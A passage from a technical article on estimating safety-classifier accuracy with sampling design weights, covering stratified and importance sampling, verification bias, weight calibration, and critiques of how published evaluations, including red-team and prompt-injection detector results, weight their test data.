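| Neyman, assuming none hidden | 41 | 2,653 | 186 | 0.026 | 0.38 |
| Neyman, assuming 300 hidden | 1,948 | 858 | 74 | 0.046 | 0.067 |
| Compromise | 1,440 | 1,300 | 140 | 0.037 | 0.071 |

The original plan put far too many labels in the flagged stratum. If the ordinary stratum is free of harm, Neyman allocation cuts the standard error from 0.042 to 0.026, which would otherwise take about two and a half times as many labels. But Neyman allocation labels only 41 of the 900,000 ordinary conversations. If 300 of the 900,000 are harmful, about 99% of samples would contain none of them. In those samples, the estimates would centre on 0.875, with narrow intervals, when the true AUC is 0.823. The 0.38 in the table is so large because the remaining 1% of samples would give very different estimates.

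Three hundred harmful conversations would raise the stratum's optimal allocation from 41 labels to 1,948, but they are only one in 3,000 of its conversations, so a pilot sample could easily miss them. *Efficient estimation of weighted treatment effects* proves that the optimal plan samples every stratum, but the proof assumes that every stratum's standard deviation is above zero, and a pilot that finds no harm will estimate it at almost zero. The compromise in the last row is a better choice because it comes close to the best plan if the 300 are there, and beats the original plan whether or not they are.

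Another option is to label in waves. *M-estimation under Two-Phase Multiwave Sampling with Applications to Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) uses labels from earlier waves to set each stratum's labelling probabilities in the next. This works well for a stratum like the borderline one, where a few hundred labels show roughly how common harm is. For the ordinary stratum, a team should set the minimum number of labels in advance and not lower it if the first wave contains no harmful conversations.

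### If reviewers label only flagged conversations

Many companies already have a large set of labels because reviewers check whatever the filter flags. Suppose the team in the example labels all 2,000 flagged conversations and nothing else. It would get an AUC of 0.600 using only those conversations, or 0.966 if it assumed that everything unflagged is benign. The AUC on the traffic is 0.875, but the team can't calculate that from these labels. Weighting doesn't help, because unflagged conversations have an inclusion probability of zero. Their design weight, one divided by that probability, is undefined, and there are no labelled ones to weight.

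Medical researchers call this verification bias. After a screening test, usually only the patients who test positive have a biopsy. According to *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, verifying only the positives makes sensitivity look too high and specificity (one minus the false positive rate) look too low. Using a better reference test for the positives than for the negatives makes both sensitivity and specificity look too high. This resembles sending flagged conversations to experts and the rest to an automatic judge, a language model that assigns labels.

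*Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) gives an example with 500 patients. Imaging finds an abnormality in 100 of them, of whom 75 have a biopsy and 50 are found to have the disease. Of the 400 patients with normal images, only 40 have a biopsy, and 5 are found to have the disease. Among biopsied patients, sensitivity is 91% and specificity is 58%. The standard correction scales each group back up to its full size, so a biopsied patient with a normal image represents 10 patients and one with an abnormal image represents 1.33. These factors work like design weights, although the patients chose for themselves whether to have the biopsy. After the correction, the test looks specific rather than sensitive, with a sensitivity of 57% and a specificity of 91%.

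However, a few patients can change the corrected estimate substantially. If two of the 40 patients had been diseased instead of five, the corrected sensitivity would be 77%. With one it would be 87%, and with none 100%. Cronin and Vickers examined the effect on AUC by simulating 5,000 patients and a test with a true AUC of 0.75. When 10% of the patients were verified, mostly those with high test results, five repetitions gave corrected AUCs from 0.550 to 0.852. Over 2,000 repetitions, the corrected AUC averaged 0.758, close to the true value, but nominal 95% bootstrap intervals contained the true value only 77% of the time. The estimates were about as precise as those from a fully verified study of 100 patients.

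They then changed who was verified:

| Share verified | Who was verified | Middle 95% of corrected AUCs | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Mostly patients with high results | 0.577 to 0.860 | 77% |
| 10% | 6% of the lowest tenth, rising to 14% of the highest | 0.677 to 0.820 | 93% |
| 60% | Almost nobody in the lowest three tenths | 0.552 to 0.819 | 67% |

About 500 biopsies spread over the whole range did better than 3,000 with none from the bottom. A safety team that has reviewed a huge number of flagged conversations but no unflagged ones is in the situation shown in the last row, or a worse one.

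Other corrections can't fill the gap either. *Correcting for partial verification bias in diagnostic accuracy studies* (2025) describes weighting each verified patient by the inverse of their estimated probability of verification, usually from a logistic regression. It also describes a "doubly robust" method that adds a model of the disease and still works if one of the two models is wrong. But if nobody below some test result was verified, there are no patients there to weight, and the disease model has to extrapolate. Cronin and Vickers advise against corrected estimates for prostate-test levels at which no man has a biopsy.

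They suggest that new studies verify a random sample of the patients who test negative. In moderation, this means setting a minimum sampling rate for every conversation, however harmless it looks. Pinterest achieves the same effect by adding a small constant to every risk score. Checking apparent negatives is also less risky in moderation than in medicine, where an extra biopsy can injure a healthy patient. The original plan in the example already sampled the ordinary stratum at a rate of 0.1%.

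A minimum sampling rate removes the bias, but it doesn't guarantee a precise estimate. If 300 of 900,000 conversations are harmful, reviewers would have to label about 9,000 to have a 95% chance of finding even one.

The same problem arises when a team picks conversations by a fixed rule, such as labeling the ones the classifier is least sure about. In *Sampling Bias Compensation for Robust Evaluation of Audio Classification Systems*, Naranjo-Alcazar, Mesaros and colleagues (2026) tested several such rules on 1,620 sound recordings and tried to correct the bias with weights estimated afterwards. Weights from a logistic regression worked well when the rule picked recordings unlike those already chosen. They overcorrected when the rule was based on clusters, and corrected nothing when it picked recordings the classifier was unsure about. A team that draws conversations at random with unequal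 probabilities, and stores those probabilities, doesn't have to estimate the weights.

### Strata built from scores

A classifier's own score is an obvious variable to stratify on because it determines the ranks used to calculate the AUC. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026) tested why score strata help by randomly shuffling the scores among the items in each group. The strata kept their sizes but were no longer related to quality, and the error returned to about what it was without strata. Score strata help only to the extent that the scores separate items with different human labels.

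Uninformative strata can make an estimate worse if their sampling rates differ. *Evaluating and comparing biomarkers* compares two designs that include every patient with the disease and an equal number of healthy controls. One draws the controls at random. The other splits them at the median of a covariate, such as age, and draws as many controls from each side of the median as there are patients on that side. If the covariate and the marker are strongly correlated, in either direction, the stratified design gives a more precise AUC. If they are nearly uncorrelated, the random design does, because the stratified design's unequal weights add variance and its strata don't reduce it.

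The paper also gives a real example where the full-sample result is known. Among 570 men due for a prostate biopsy, a urine marker had an AUC 0.117 higher than the standard blood test. From these men, Huang drew 120 with cancer and 120 without, matching the numbers in each of three age groups. The weighted difference in this subsample was 0.111 (p = 0.021). The unweighted difference was 0.092 (p = 0.061), so an analyst who ignored the sampling design would have missed a real difference at the 5% level.

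An automatic judge can make the strata even more informative. Suppose a judge reads all 900,000 ordinary conversations and marks 3,000 as harmful, including 240 of the 300 that actually are harmful. The team can put the marked conversations in their own stratum. Neyman allocation for the four strata then assigns about 146 labels to that stratum and 1,320 to the rest of the ordinary traffic. The standard error drops from 0.067 to 0.044, a reduction that would otherwise require more than twice as many labels. The judge is wrong about 92% of the conversations it marks, but this doesn't bias the estimate, because the team uses its verdicts only to choose which conversations reviewers label.

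### A separate probability for each conversation

Importance sampling takes this further by giving each conversation its own selection probability. *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL* (Ma and Candès, 2026) derives the best probabilities for a wide range of statistics. Each item's probability should be proportional to √c, where c is the variance its unknown label is expected to contribute. This is Neyman allocation with one item per stratum.

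Their examples include Kendall's tau with a binary label, for which c = p(x)[1 − p(x)] × [1 − 2F(x)]². Here p(x) is the chance that item x is positive, given what phase one shows, and F(x) is the share of all items with lower scores. An uncertain label matters most at the top or bottom of the ranking and not at all in the middle. The same calculation for the AUC gives

c = p(x)[1 − p(x)] × { [F₀(x) − AUC]/p − [1 − F₁(x) − AUC]/(1 − p) }²

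where p is the base rate, and F₀(x) and F₁(x) are the shares of benign and harmful conversations with lower scores. When harm is rare, the second fraction is negligible, and the best sampling probability is roughly proportional to √p(x) × |F₀(x) − AUC|.

In the running example, the last factor is 0.39 for a low score and 0.12 for a high one. If two conversations are equally likely to be harmful, the one with the low score should be about three times as likely to enter the sample. But 10% of high-scoring conversations are harmful, compared with 0.05% of low-scoring ones, so a high-scoring conversation should still be about four times as likely to be sampled. The formula gives a sampling probability of zero to a conversation that outscores a share of benign traffic exactly equal to the AUC, which is another reason to set a minimum.

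The formula depends on accurate estimates of p(x). Ma and Candès warn that setting each labelling probability separately makes the plan too sensitive to errors in these estimates, so their method fits a smooth curve that maps uncertainty to labelling probability. They tested it on chest X-rays, estimating how the odds of an enlarged heart differ between patients over and under 40. With the best labelling probabilities, and with model predictions used in place of missing labels, the effective sample size reached nearly three times the number of labels.

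Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026), in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, combine strata with importance sampling to estimate a deployed classifier's error rate. They give each stratum labels in proportion to its size, because they consider Neyman allocation generally infeasible: estimating the variances would itself take a lot of labels. Within each stratum, conversations with a higher uncertainty score are more likely to be drawn. The estimator is

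Error rate = Σⱼ Wⱼ × (1/nⱼ) Σₖ z(xₖ) × pⱼ(xₖ)/qⱼ(xₖ)

Wⱼ is stratum j's share of the traffic, and nⱼ is its number of labels. z is 1 if the classifier got the item wrong and 0 otherwise. The last ratio is the item's probability of being drawn under uniform sampling from its stratum, divided by its probability under the sampling scheme actually used.

The method beats ordinary stratified sampling when uneven drawing reduces the variance within strata, averaged over strata by size. It can therefore win overall even if it does worse in some of them. The published condition for beating plain importance sampling contains a mistake. The proof treats the average importance-weighted error in stratum j as the stratum's error rate eⱼ, but under plain importance sampling it is eⱼWⱼ/rⱼ, where rⱼ is the share of draws that fall in the stratum. With that corrected, combining the two methods is at least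 as good when

Σⱼ Wⱼ(Wⱼ/rⱼ − 1)Tⱼ + Var(eⱼWⱼ/rⱼ) ≥ 0

where Tⱼ is the variance of z × pⱼ/qⱼ within the stratum, and the second term is a variance across strata, each counted in proportion to rⱼ. The second term always favours stratifying. The first counts against it when plain importance sampling would have sent extra labels to the most variable strata, because proportional allocation takes those labels away again.

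The experiments used six datasets. The table gives each method's relative efficiency, which is the mean squared error of simple random sampling divided by that of the method, so higher is better.

| Dataset | Error rate | Labels | Stratified | Importance | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 1.0% | 100 | 0.95 | 7.84 | 8.97 |
| MNIST | 1.0% | 1,400 | 0.99 | 7.82 | 9.27 |
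| Breast cancer | 2.5% | 50 | 1.24 | 0.92 | 1.65 |
| Credit default | 18.9% | 500 | 1.11 | 1.02 | 1.42 |
| CIFAR10 (photographs) | 18.8% | 200 | 1.01 | 1.12 | 1.66 |
| CIFAR10 | 18.8% | 750 | 1.21 | 1.62 | 1.59 |
| Pen-written digits | 3.8% | 40 | – | 2.28 | 2.52 |
| Pen-written digits | 3.8% | 80 | – | 3.44 | 2.20 |
| Company data | 0.4% | 500 | 2.57 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Company data | 0.4% | 2,500 | 2.43 | 4.86 | 4.53 |

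The combined method did worse than plain importance sampling three times. The differences on CIFAR10 and the company data are well within the simulation's margin of error. The difference on pen-written digits is larger, though the paper's appendix lists importance sampling's efficiency there as 1.65, not 3.44. An adaptive form of importance sampling, which updates its probabilities as labels arrive, did even better on MNIST, with efficiencies of 10.31 and 12.82. The company data, with 342,035 items and very few errors, are the most similar to safety traffic. On those data, labels chosen by the combined method were worth about six times as many random labels at the smaller budget.

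These gains are for error rates and may not carry over to an AUC. Correctly classified items contribute zero to an error rate, so the ideal plan would draw only errors. But every conversation belongs to many of the pairs that make up an AUC, and a sample of errors alone would leave out most of what the classifier gets right. A team also can't estimate an AUC for each stratum and average the results, because most harmful-benign pairs span two strata. It could still use the same draws, but it would weight each one by 1/[nⱼqⱼ(x)], compute one weighted AUC from all of them, and choose probabilities with the AUC formula above instead of by closeness to a threshold.

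### Calibrating the pairs

Phase one is useful again after the labels are in. Zhang, Mao and Wang (2026), in *Risk-matched case-control sampling and semiparametric weight calibration for efficient biomarker assessment*, study medical cohorts in which researchers know who became ill and have cheap data on everyone, but can afford an expensive marker for only some. Their sampling plan has three steps:

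1. Fit a preliminary risk model to the cheap data. Divide the cohort into three risk groups with equal numbers of cases (people who became ill), then split each group into cases and controls.
2. Give half the sample to cases, or take them all if there are fewer. Risk groups in which the preliminary model fits the cases worse get more of them.
3. Spread the controls over the risk groups in the same proportions as the cases.

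Choosing the cut-points among cases matters when cases are rare, because dividing the whole cohort into three equal groups would put most of the cases in the top group.

They then adjust the weights of the pairs. The preliminary model has a known AUC in the full cohort, and the subsample gives a weighted estimate of the same AUC. Any gap between the two is sampling error, and the AUC of the final model, which includes the expensive marker, probably has a similar error. The calibration multiplies the weight of each case-control pair by a factor that closes the gap for the preliminary model. This is the same as correcting the final estimate directly:

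Calibrated AUC = weighted AUC + γ × (preliminary AUC in full cohort − preliminary AUC in subsample)

The coefficient γ comes from a weighted regression, without an intercept, of the final model's pair comparisons on the preliminary model's.

Each simulated cohort had 10,000 people, of whom 600 were measured for the expensive marker. When 8% of people were ill and the cheap variable was strongly predictive, the AUC estimate using design weights alone was about 20% to 55% as efficient as one from the full cohort, depending on the sampling plan. Calibration raised this to between 85% and 90%. The next table shows efficiency relative to a plain case-control sample with design weights, in settings where the final model's AUC was about 0.83 to 0.85.

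| Sampling plan | 8% ill: weights only | 8% ill: calibrated | 3% ill: weights only | 3% ill: calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 2.46 | 4.49 | 1.55 | 1.82 |
| Neyman | 2.39 | 4.57 | 1.46 | 1.83 |
| Risk-matched | 2.23 | 4.52 | 1.33 | 1.81 |
| Equal numbers per risk group | 1.92 | 4.39 | 1.32 | 1.81 |

For the AUC, calibration mattered much more than the choice of plan, and the risk-matched plan had no advantage over the proportional one. The Neyman plan here minimised the variance of a regression coefficient, so the table doesn't show how well a Neyman plan designed for the AUC would do.

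Conditions in the simulations favoured calibration. A typical difference in the expensive marker changed the log-odds of illness by about 0.2, compared with 1.5 for the cheap variable, so the preliminary and final models ordered most pairs the same way. When the cheap variable was weaker and 8% were ill, the risk-matched plan with calibration had an efficiency of 4.55 if the marker had no effect and 3.12 if it did. In a cohort of 1,998 Taiwanese patients with precancerous mouth lesions, the plan and calibration together were at most 1.35 times as efficient as the plain design.

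In moderation, phase one lacks the outcomes, so an automatic judge's provisional labels would have to replace them, both in forming the strata and in the calibration. The preliminary AUC would then be the classifier's AUC against the judge's labels, computed once for all the traffic and once, with design weights, for the conversations that reviewers labelled. If these are 0.88 and 0.90, the weighted AUC from expert labels is 0.875, and γ is 0.8, then the calibrated AUC is 0.875 + 0.8 × (0.88 − 0.90), or 0.859.

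Zhang and colleagues' formula for γ doesn't apply here, because the judge and the experts disagree about which conversations form the harmful-benign pairs. Instead, γ can be estimated by computing the expert-based and judge-based AUCs in each jackknife replicate, then dividing their covariance by the variance of the judge-based AUC. The judge's mistakes add little bias in large samples, because its two AUCs estimate the same number and their difference averages about zero, but a poor judge does little to reduce the standard error. If r is the correlation between the expert-based and judge-based AUCs across replicates, calibration multiplies the standard error by about √(1 − r²). A correlation of 0.9 would reduce the example's standard error from 0.044 to 0.019, while a correlation of 0.5 would reduce it only to 0.038.

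## How published safety-classifier evaluations weight their data

Published evaluations of safety classifiers generally lack design weights, but combining results from several test sets still requires weighting them. Some developers choose weights that reflect how much each kind of error matters to them. Others pool all their prompts, so the weights depend on how many prompts of each kind they happened to collect.

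### Weights that express costs

Kramár and colleagues used nine test sets to measure how well probes and prompted language models detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Two sets represent general traffic, one with short coding prompts and the other with coding requests padded with public code to an average of more than 900,000 tokens. Two contain hard benign cases, such as a question about how a well-known data breach happened. The other five contain attacks. Each classifier's final score is a weighted average of its error rates, with a weight of 50 for false positives on general traffic, 5 for missed attacks and 2 for false positives on hard benign cases.

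The table shows five of the 16 classifiers. The mean linear probe scores every token and averages the scores. The attention probe learns which tokens to give more weight in the average. The selected probe, which the team used in further experiments, computes this weighted average over short windows of text and takes the highest value.

| Error rate (%) | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Selected probe | Attention probe | Mean linear probe |
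|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General, short | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 1.1 |
| General, long | 0.7 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 0.0 | 0.5 |
| Hard benign, short | 14.1 | 6.7 | 6.7 | 10.1 | 11.4 |
| Hard benign, multi-turn | 19.7 | 13.1 | 11.5 | 3.3 | 8.2 |
| Attacks, short | 8.6 | 16.0 | 8.6 | 10.0 | 13.7 |
| Attacks, long | 6.1 | 13.4 | 3.0 | 87.9 | 99.1 |
| Attacks, multi-turn | 13.5 | 20.9 | 26.3 | 35.9 | 63.3 |
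| Known jailbreaks | 8.7 | 10.6 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 70.5 |
| Automated red-teaming | 20.7 | 33.9 | 42.5 | 43.4 | 47.6 |
| **Weighted error (rank of 16)** | 2.04 (1st) | 2.21 (2nd) | 2.64 (6th) | 3.53 (9th) | 6.18 (13th) |

The mean linear probe misses 13.7% of short attacks but 99.1% of long ones, because averaging over hundreds of thousands of harmless tokens dilutes the signal from a short harmful request. Its miss rate on real attacks could be almost anywhere between these figures, depending on what share are long. It would miss 18% if 5% were long and the rest short, and 56% if half were long.

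The printed formula gives each test set a weight of 50, 5 or 2, but the published scores match only if these weights apply to the average of each group. The five attack sets then share a weight of 5 and the two hard benign sets share a weight of 2, so each of those seven sets has a weight of 1, while each general-traffic set has a weight of 25. Missing nearly every long attack adds only 1.7 points to the mean linear probe's score.

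A large weight on a small set also makes the score noisy. The long general-traffic set has only 812 prompts, and Flash's error rate there corresponds to six false positives and Pro's to two. That difference of four prompts changes the score by 0.22 points, more than the 0.17-point gap between the two models.

### Why these are not design weights

Kramár and colleagues chose their weights by judgement. They wanted the classifier almost never to flag general traffic but could accept some false positives on security questions. They first gave missed attacks a weight of 1, then raised it to 5 because the miss rates were extremely high. Such an adjustment is sensible for weights that express how much each type of error matters, but it would be an error for design weights, which follow from the sampling plan and may not be changed because someone dislikes the results. An automated search for probe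 designs, run earlier in the project, instead minimised the largest of several weighted error rates, with weights from 4 to 200.

The team also used the weights to set each probe's threshold and to choose the best of 100 training runs, so different weights would have produced different classifiers as well as different final scores.

Kramár and colleagues also published results with the original weight of 1 for missed attacks:

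| Classifier | Error and rank with 50, 5, 2 | Error and rank with 50, 1, 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.04 (1st of 16) | 1.32 (8th of 15) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.21 (2nd) | 0.94 (4th) |
| Selected probe | 2.64 (6th) | 0.88 (2nd) |
| Attention probe | 3.53 (9th) | 0.94 (3rd) |
| Mean linear probe | 6.18 (13th) | 1.63 (9th) |

The two Gemini models have no threshold to adjust, so their error rates are the same in both columns and only the weights reverse their order. The probes' error rates differ between columns because their thresholds moved. The selected probe's false positive rate on short general prompts fell from 0.7% to 0.2%, while its miss rate on short attacks rose from 8.6% to 16.7%. The attention probe came third despite missing 92% of long attacks.

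To turn error rates into an expected cost on traffic, an evaluator needs both costs and traffic shares. Let p be the base rate, pₐ the share of harmful traffic that is of type a, and q_b the share of benign traffic that is of type b. If c is the cost of one error, then

Cost per conversation = p Σₐ pₐ cₐ × (miss rate)ₐ + (1 − p) Σ_b q_b c_b × (false positive rate)_b

A single weight per group, such as 50, has to represent the group's share of traffic multiplied by the severity of an error in that group. The study doesn't present its score as an expected loss, but reading it as one shows how the weights can conflict with the team's priorities. Suppose that one conversation in 1,000 is an attack and that 2% of benign traffic is hard. The weights then imply that one missed attack is as bad as about 98 false positives on general traffic. They also imply that a false positive on a hard benign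 case is about twice as bad as one on general traffic, the opposite of what the team wanted. The weights match the team's preference only if hard cases make up more than 3.8% of benign traffic.

Traffic shares can also determine which classifier misses fewer attacks. The attention probe misses 10.0% of short attacks and 87.9% of long ones, while Pro misses 16.0% and 13.4%. If all attacks were of these two types, the attention probe would miss fewer than Pro only when long attacks were under 7.5% of the total. The study does not estimate this share. Its general-traffic sets are not probability samples either. The short set mixes user prompts with other data, and its test split is restricted to coding. The long set is synthetic.

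Kramár and colleagues report AUCs for their probe designs only on public datasets about subjects such as ethics and news. The attention probe was among the best on these datasets, with a median AUC of about 0.98. The training and test data came from the same distribution, so these results could not reveal the probe's problem with long prompts.

### Benign traffic on one side, red-teaming on the other

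Anthropic's evaluation in *Constitutional Classifiers++* doesn't combine false positives and false negatives into one score. Cunningham and colleagues report a 0.05% flag rate on production traffic from a shadow deployment, in which the system recorded flags without blocking anything. They don't report labelling the flagged conversations, so 0.05% is the share of traffic flagged rather than a measured false positive rate. If harmful conversations are rare, however, the false positive rate can be at most slightly above 0.05%, even if every flag was a mistake.

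One published evaluation measured robustness by the number of "high-risk vulnerabilities" that paid red-teamers found per thousand queries. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that gets detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. An answer counts as detailed if it satisfies at least half as many grading criteria as an answer from a model without safeguards.

| System | Red-team queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 queries | Production traffic refused |
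|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| One classifier reading both together | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage version | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Final system, with a probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The final system has the lowest discovery rate, but that rate is based on a single discovery. If the final and oldest systems were equally vulnerable per query, the final one would still compare this well about 15% of the time. That calculation treats queries as independent, although one person can send thousands while refining the same idea. Anthropic also changed the payments and replaced half of the questions before testing the last two systems, which makes those systems harder to compare with the earlier ones.

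The discovery rate per query depends on the red-teamers' skill, what Anthropic pays them and how many queries they send before succeeding, so it is not a miss rate on harmful traffic. Cunningham and colleagues use it because it adjusts for the different amounts of testing each system received. It is a reasonable measure of how hard a system is to break, which for weapons information may matter more than the share of ordinary misuse the system catches.

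The study also has a conventional test set, the roughly 7,000 red-team exchanges mentioned earlier. They come only from people whose exchanges weren't in the training data, so a classifier can't do well by recognising one person's style. With thresholds set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, about 1.4% of attacks succeeded against the best linear probe, close to the result for a small language model trained for the task. However, the probe flagged more benign scientific requests, and setting the threshold on general chat doesn't control for that.

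WildChat was also an imperfect guide to production traffic. The first two systems in the table both refused 0.1% of WildChat, but they refused 0.073% and 0.038% of production traffic. They protected different Claude models, so some of the difference may come from their users.

Measuring one class on traffic and the other on a separate collection also produced the misleadingly high AUC of 0.963 in the three-stratum example. Here it could make the AUC too low instead, because paid experts probably write harder attacks than most people who misuse a chatbot. However, determined attackers adapt to whatever a company deploys.

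### Detection at a fixed false positive rate

Published safety-classifier evaluations usually report how many attacks a classifier catches at a fixed false positive rate, instead of an AUC. One reason is that a company may decide it can mistakenly refuse one benign conversation in 1,000, and then it needs to know what the classifier catches at that setting. The part of the ROC curve with false positive rates below 0.1% contributes at most 0.001 to the AUC, so two classifiers can have almost the same AUC and perform very differently in that range.

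When harm is rare, a team can also easily set the threshold from unlabelled traffic, because nearly all of it is benign and the share of conversations flagged is close to the false positive rate. If one conversation in 10,000 is harmful, a threshold that flags 0.1% of traffic has a false positive rate between 0.09% and about 0.1%. The approximation gets worse as the base rate of harm approaches the target false positive rate.

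The probes in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* differ in this way across the 12 language models tested. Among results with an AUC above 0.96, the share of harmful prompts caught at a 1% false positive rate differed by up to 0.34 between models. The public safety classifiers tested on the same prompts differ even more:

| Classifier | AUC | Caught at 1% false positives |
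|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 0.998 | 99.6% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.994 | 93.2% |
| Latent Guard | 0.959 | 57.6% |
| ShieldGemma | 0.939 | 30.4% |

ShieldGemma's low figure depends heavily on the mix of benign prompts. A third of them come from XSTest, a collection of safe prompts written to look dangerous, and the rest are ordinary instructions. The study gives results for each source separately, which makes it possible to recalculate the AUC for other mixes:

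| Benign prompts | ShieldGemma's AUC | Caught at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary only | 0.994 | 90% |
| XSTest only | 0.830 | 26% |
| Two-thirds ordinary, as in the study | 0.939 | 30% |
| 99% ordinary | 0.992 | not recoverable |

Representative benign data is therefore still needed when detection is measured at a fixed false positive rate. It can matter even more there, because the highest-scoring benign prompts determine the threshold, and hard cases are over-represented among them. The last row has no detection figure because the threshold for a new mix depends on the full distribution of scores, not just on the two separate results. The study recommends reporting detection at a low false positive rate and stating which benign prompts were used.

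The 1% threshold is also imprecise, because it depends on the seven or eight highest-scoring prompts among the study's 750 benign ones. A 0.1% threshold would depend on less than one prompt.

### Weighted rates and precision

A probability sample corrects the mix here as it does for the AUC. Let w be a conversation's design weight, s its score, and y its label (1 for harmful, 0 for benign). For a threshold t, the sums run over the labelled conversations, and 1[s ≥ t] is 1 if the conversation is flagged and 0 otherwise:

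True positive rate = Σ w y 1[s ≥ t] / Σ w y
False positive rate = Σ w (1 − y) 1[s ≥ t] / Σ w (1 − y)
Precision = Σ w y 1[s ≥ t] / Σ w 1[s ≥ t]

In the three-stratum example, suppose the system flags only high-scoring conversations. Reviewers labelled 800 of these and found 403 harmful, so the unweighted precision is 50%. After weighting, the 800 represent 1,100 harmful and 10,300 benign conversations, so precision is 1,100 / 11,400, or 9.6%. The classifier catches 55% of harmful conversations at a false positive rate of 1.0%, but about nine in ten flags are false. If human reviewers checked every flag, they would review more than ten conversations for each harmful one they found, compared with about two if precision were 50%.

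This precision has a standard error of 1.6 percentage points under a large-sample formula, which gives an interval from about 6.5% to 12.8%. Most of the uncertainty comes from the three high-scoring harmful conversations in the borderline stratum, each with a weight of 100.

Multiplying all the benign weights by a constant changes precision but not the AUC or either rate. If the team keeps a random tenth of its labelled benign conversations and forgets to multiply their weights by ten, the expected benign weight above the threshold falls from 10,300 to 1,030. Precision then appears to be 52%, while the other estimates stay about the same.

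To set a threshold at a chosen weighted false positive rate, a team can sort the labelled benign conversations from highest score to lowest and add up their weights until the sum reaches the allowed share of the total benign weight. In the example, a target of 0.1% allows a weight of 998. Each ordinary conversation has a weight of 1,000, so a single one with a high score would exceed the allowance. The 900 labels in the ordinary stratum are too few to confirm a false positive rate that low. The team would do better to count flags across all its traffic, which requires no labels, and then label a random sample of the flagged conversations. That sample is enough to estimate precision, but estimating the true positive rate also requires labels on unflagged conversations.

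Label errors matter more as harm becomes rarer. Dobi and colleagues calculate this effect for the language model that labels Pinterest's samples. If 0.1% of views involve a violation and the labeller wrongly marks 0.1% of the rest as violations, about half of the views it marks are harmless. These false labels also distort a classifier's measured detection rate. Suppose the classifier catches 80% of violations at a 1% false positive rate, the labeller finds 90% of violations, and their mistakes are unrelated. Measured against these labels, the classifier would appear to catch only 38%, because most of its apparent misses would be harmless views that the labeller wrongly marked as violations.

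Dobi and colleagues therefore tune the labeller mainly to avoid false positives. They estimate its error rates by having people check items from the same probability sample, because a convenience sample could give the wrong rates if risky content is harder to label. If the errors become large enough to matter, they correct the measured prevalence m with the standard formula (m − f) / (r − f), where f is the labeller's false positive rate and r is the share of violations it finds.

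### Pooled test sets

Pooling every prompt in an evaluation file weights each type by how many examples the file contains. *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (2026) examines what this does to the reported performance of a detector for prompt injection, meaning instructions planted in material that an AI system reads. The detector caught 94.8% of malicious records overall, with a false positive rate of 11.7%. The results by type were very different:

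| Records | Caught | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original malicious | 86.2% | – |
| Transformed malicious | 97.0% | – |
| Synthetic malicious | 99.9% | – |
| Original benign | – | 19.9% |
| Benign inside a wrapper | – | 3.2% |
| **All records** | 94.8% | 11.7% |

Adding more wrapped and synthetic records would improve both overall figures without any change to the detector. On 1,255 distinct texts without wrappers, the detector had a true positive rate of 85.8% and a false positive rate of 21.1%. According to the audit, these figures are the most relevant to independently collected material, though the developers had access to the same texts while building the detector. They are not estimates of performance on deployment traffic, because the share of each type of text in that traffic is unknown.

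OpenAI deals with the problem by warning readers. It repeats its earlier warning about the "Production Benchmarks" in its system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking. The card for its voice model GPT-Live includes a similar warning about spoken tests, whose prompts OpenAI generated from its safety policies to cover rare situations. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra responded more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol to challenging requests from production and red-teaming. These tests measure the models' own behaviour rather than a classifier's. They can show that one model outperforms another on hard cases, but without inclusion probabilities they can't show how often either fails in ordinary use.

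### Evaluations that use sampling probabilities

Examples of design weighting are easier to find just outside safety classification. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) looked for security vulnerabilities in skills, which are packages of instructions and code that extend what AI agents can do. The researchers over-sampled skills with bundled scripts and rare kinds of vulnerability. In the raw sample, 38.7% of skills were vulnerable. Weighting reduced this to 27.3%, close to the 26.1% that an automated detector found in the full collection. That agreement only partly supports the weighted estimate, because the detector's figure excludes uncertain cases, and 22 of the 50 uncertain cases that the researchers checked by hand were real vulnerabilities.

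*Counting the Uncounted* (2026) applies the method to a text classifier, using almost the same design a safety team would need. The classifier searches police crash reports for mentions that someone involved was pregnant. The researchers stratified the reports by the classifier's own probability and over-sampled those between 0.30 and 0.95, because a simple random sample would have contained mostly obvious cases. They then applied design weights to every rate.

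The sample contained 146 correct detections, representing about 5,305 reports, and one miss, representing about five. The estimated true positive rate is 99.3% without weights and 99.9% with them. Weighting raises the estimate here because the miss came from a heavily sampled stratum. In the three-stratum safety example, weighting lowered the estimate because many misses came from a lightly sampled stratum. There were no false positives, but the study acknowledges that its 27 negatives bound the false positive rate only loosely. If those 27 were a simple random sample, the rate could still be as high as 10%. The results also cover only reports that an earlier search stage had picked out, so they don't account for reports that stage missed.

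The closest example in a deployed moderation system comes from Gao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *PinSieve*. Their classifier at Pinterest screens for low-quality content rather than harm, and handles only items that simpler models couldn't decide. Items with high scores go to human reviewers, and the rest pass automatically. Reviewers also audit a random sample of the passed items, and the system records each one's probability q of being audited. The estimated miss rate is

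Miss rate = Σ over passed positives (1/q) / Σ over all labelled positives (1/q)

where q is 1 for an item that reviewers always check. Without these weights, the miss rate would be far too low. Suppose reviewers find 1,000 bad items among those with high scores, and an audit of 1% of the passed items finds two more. The unweighted miss rate is 2/1,002, or 0.2%, but the two audited items represent 200, so the weighted rate is 200/1,200, or 17%.

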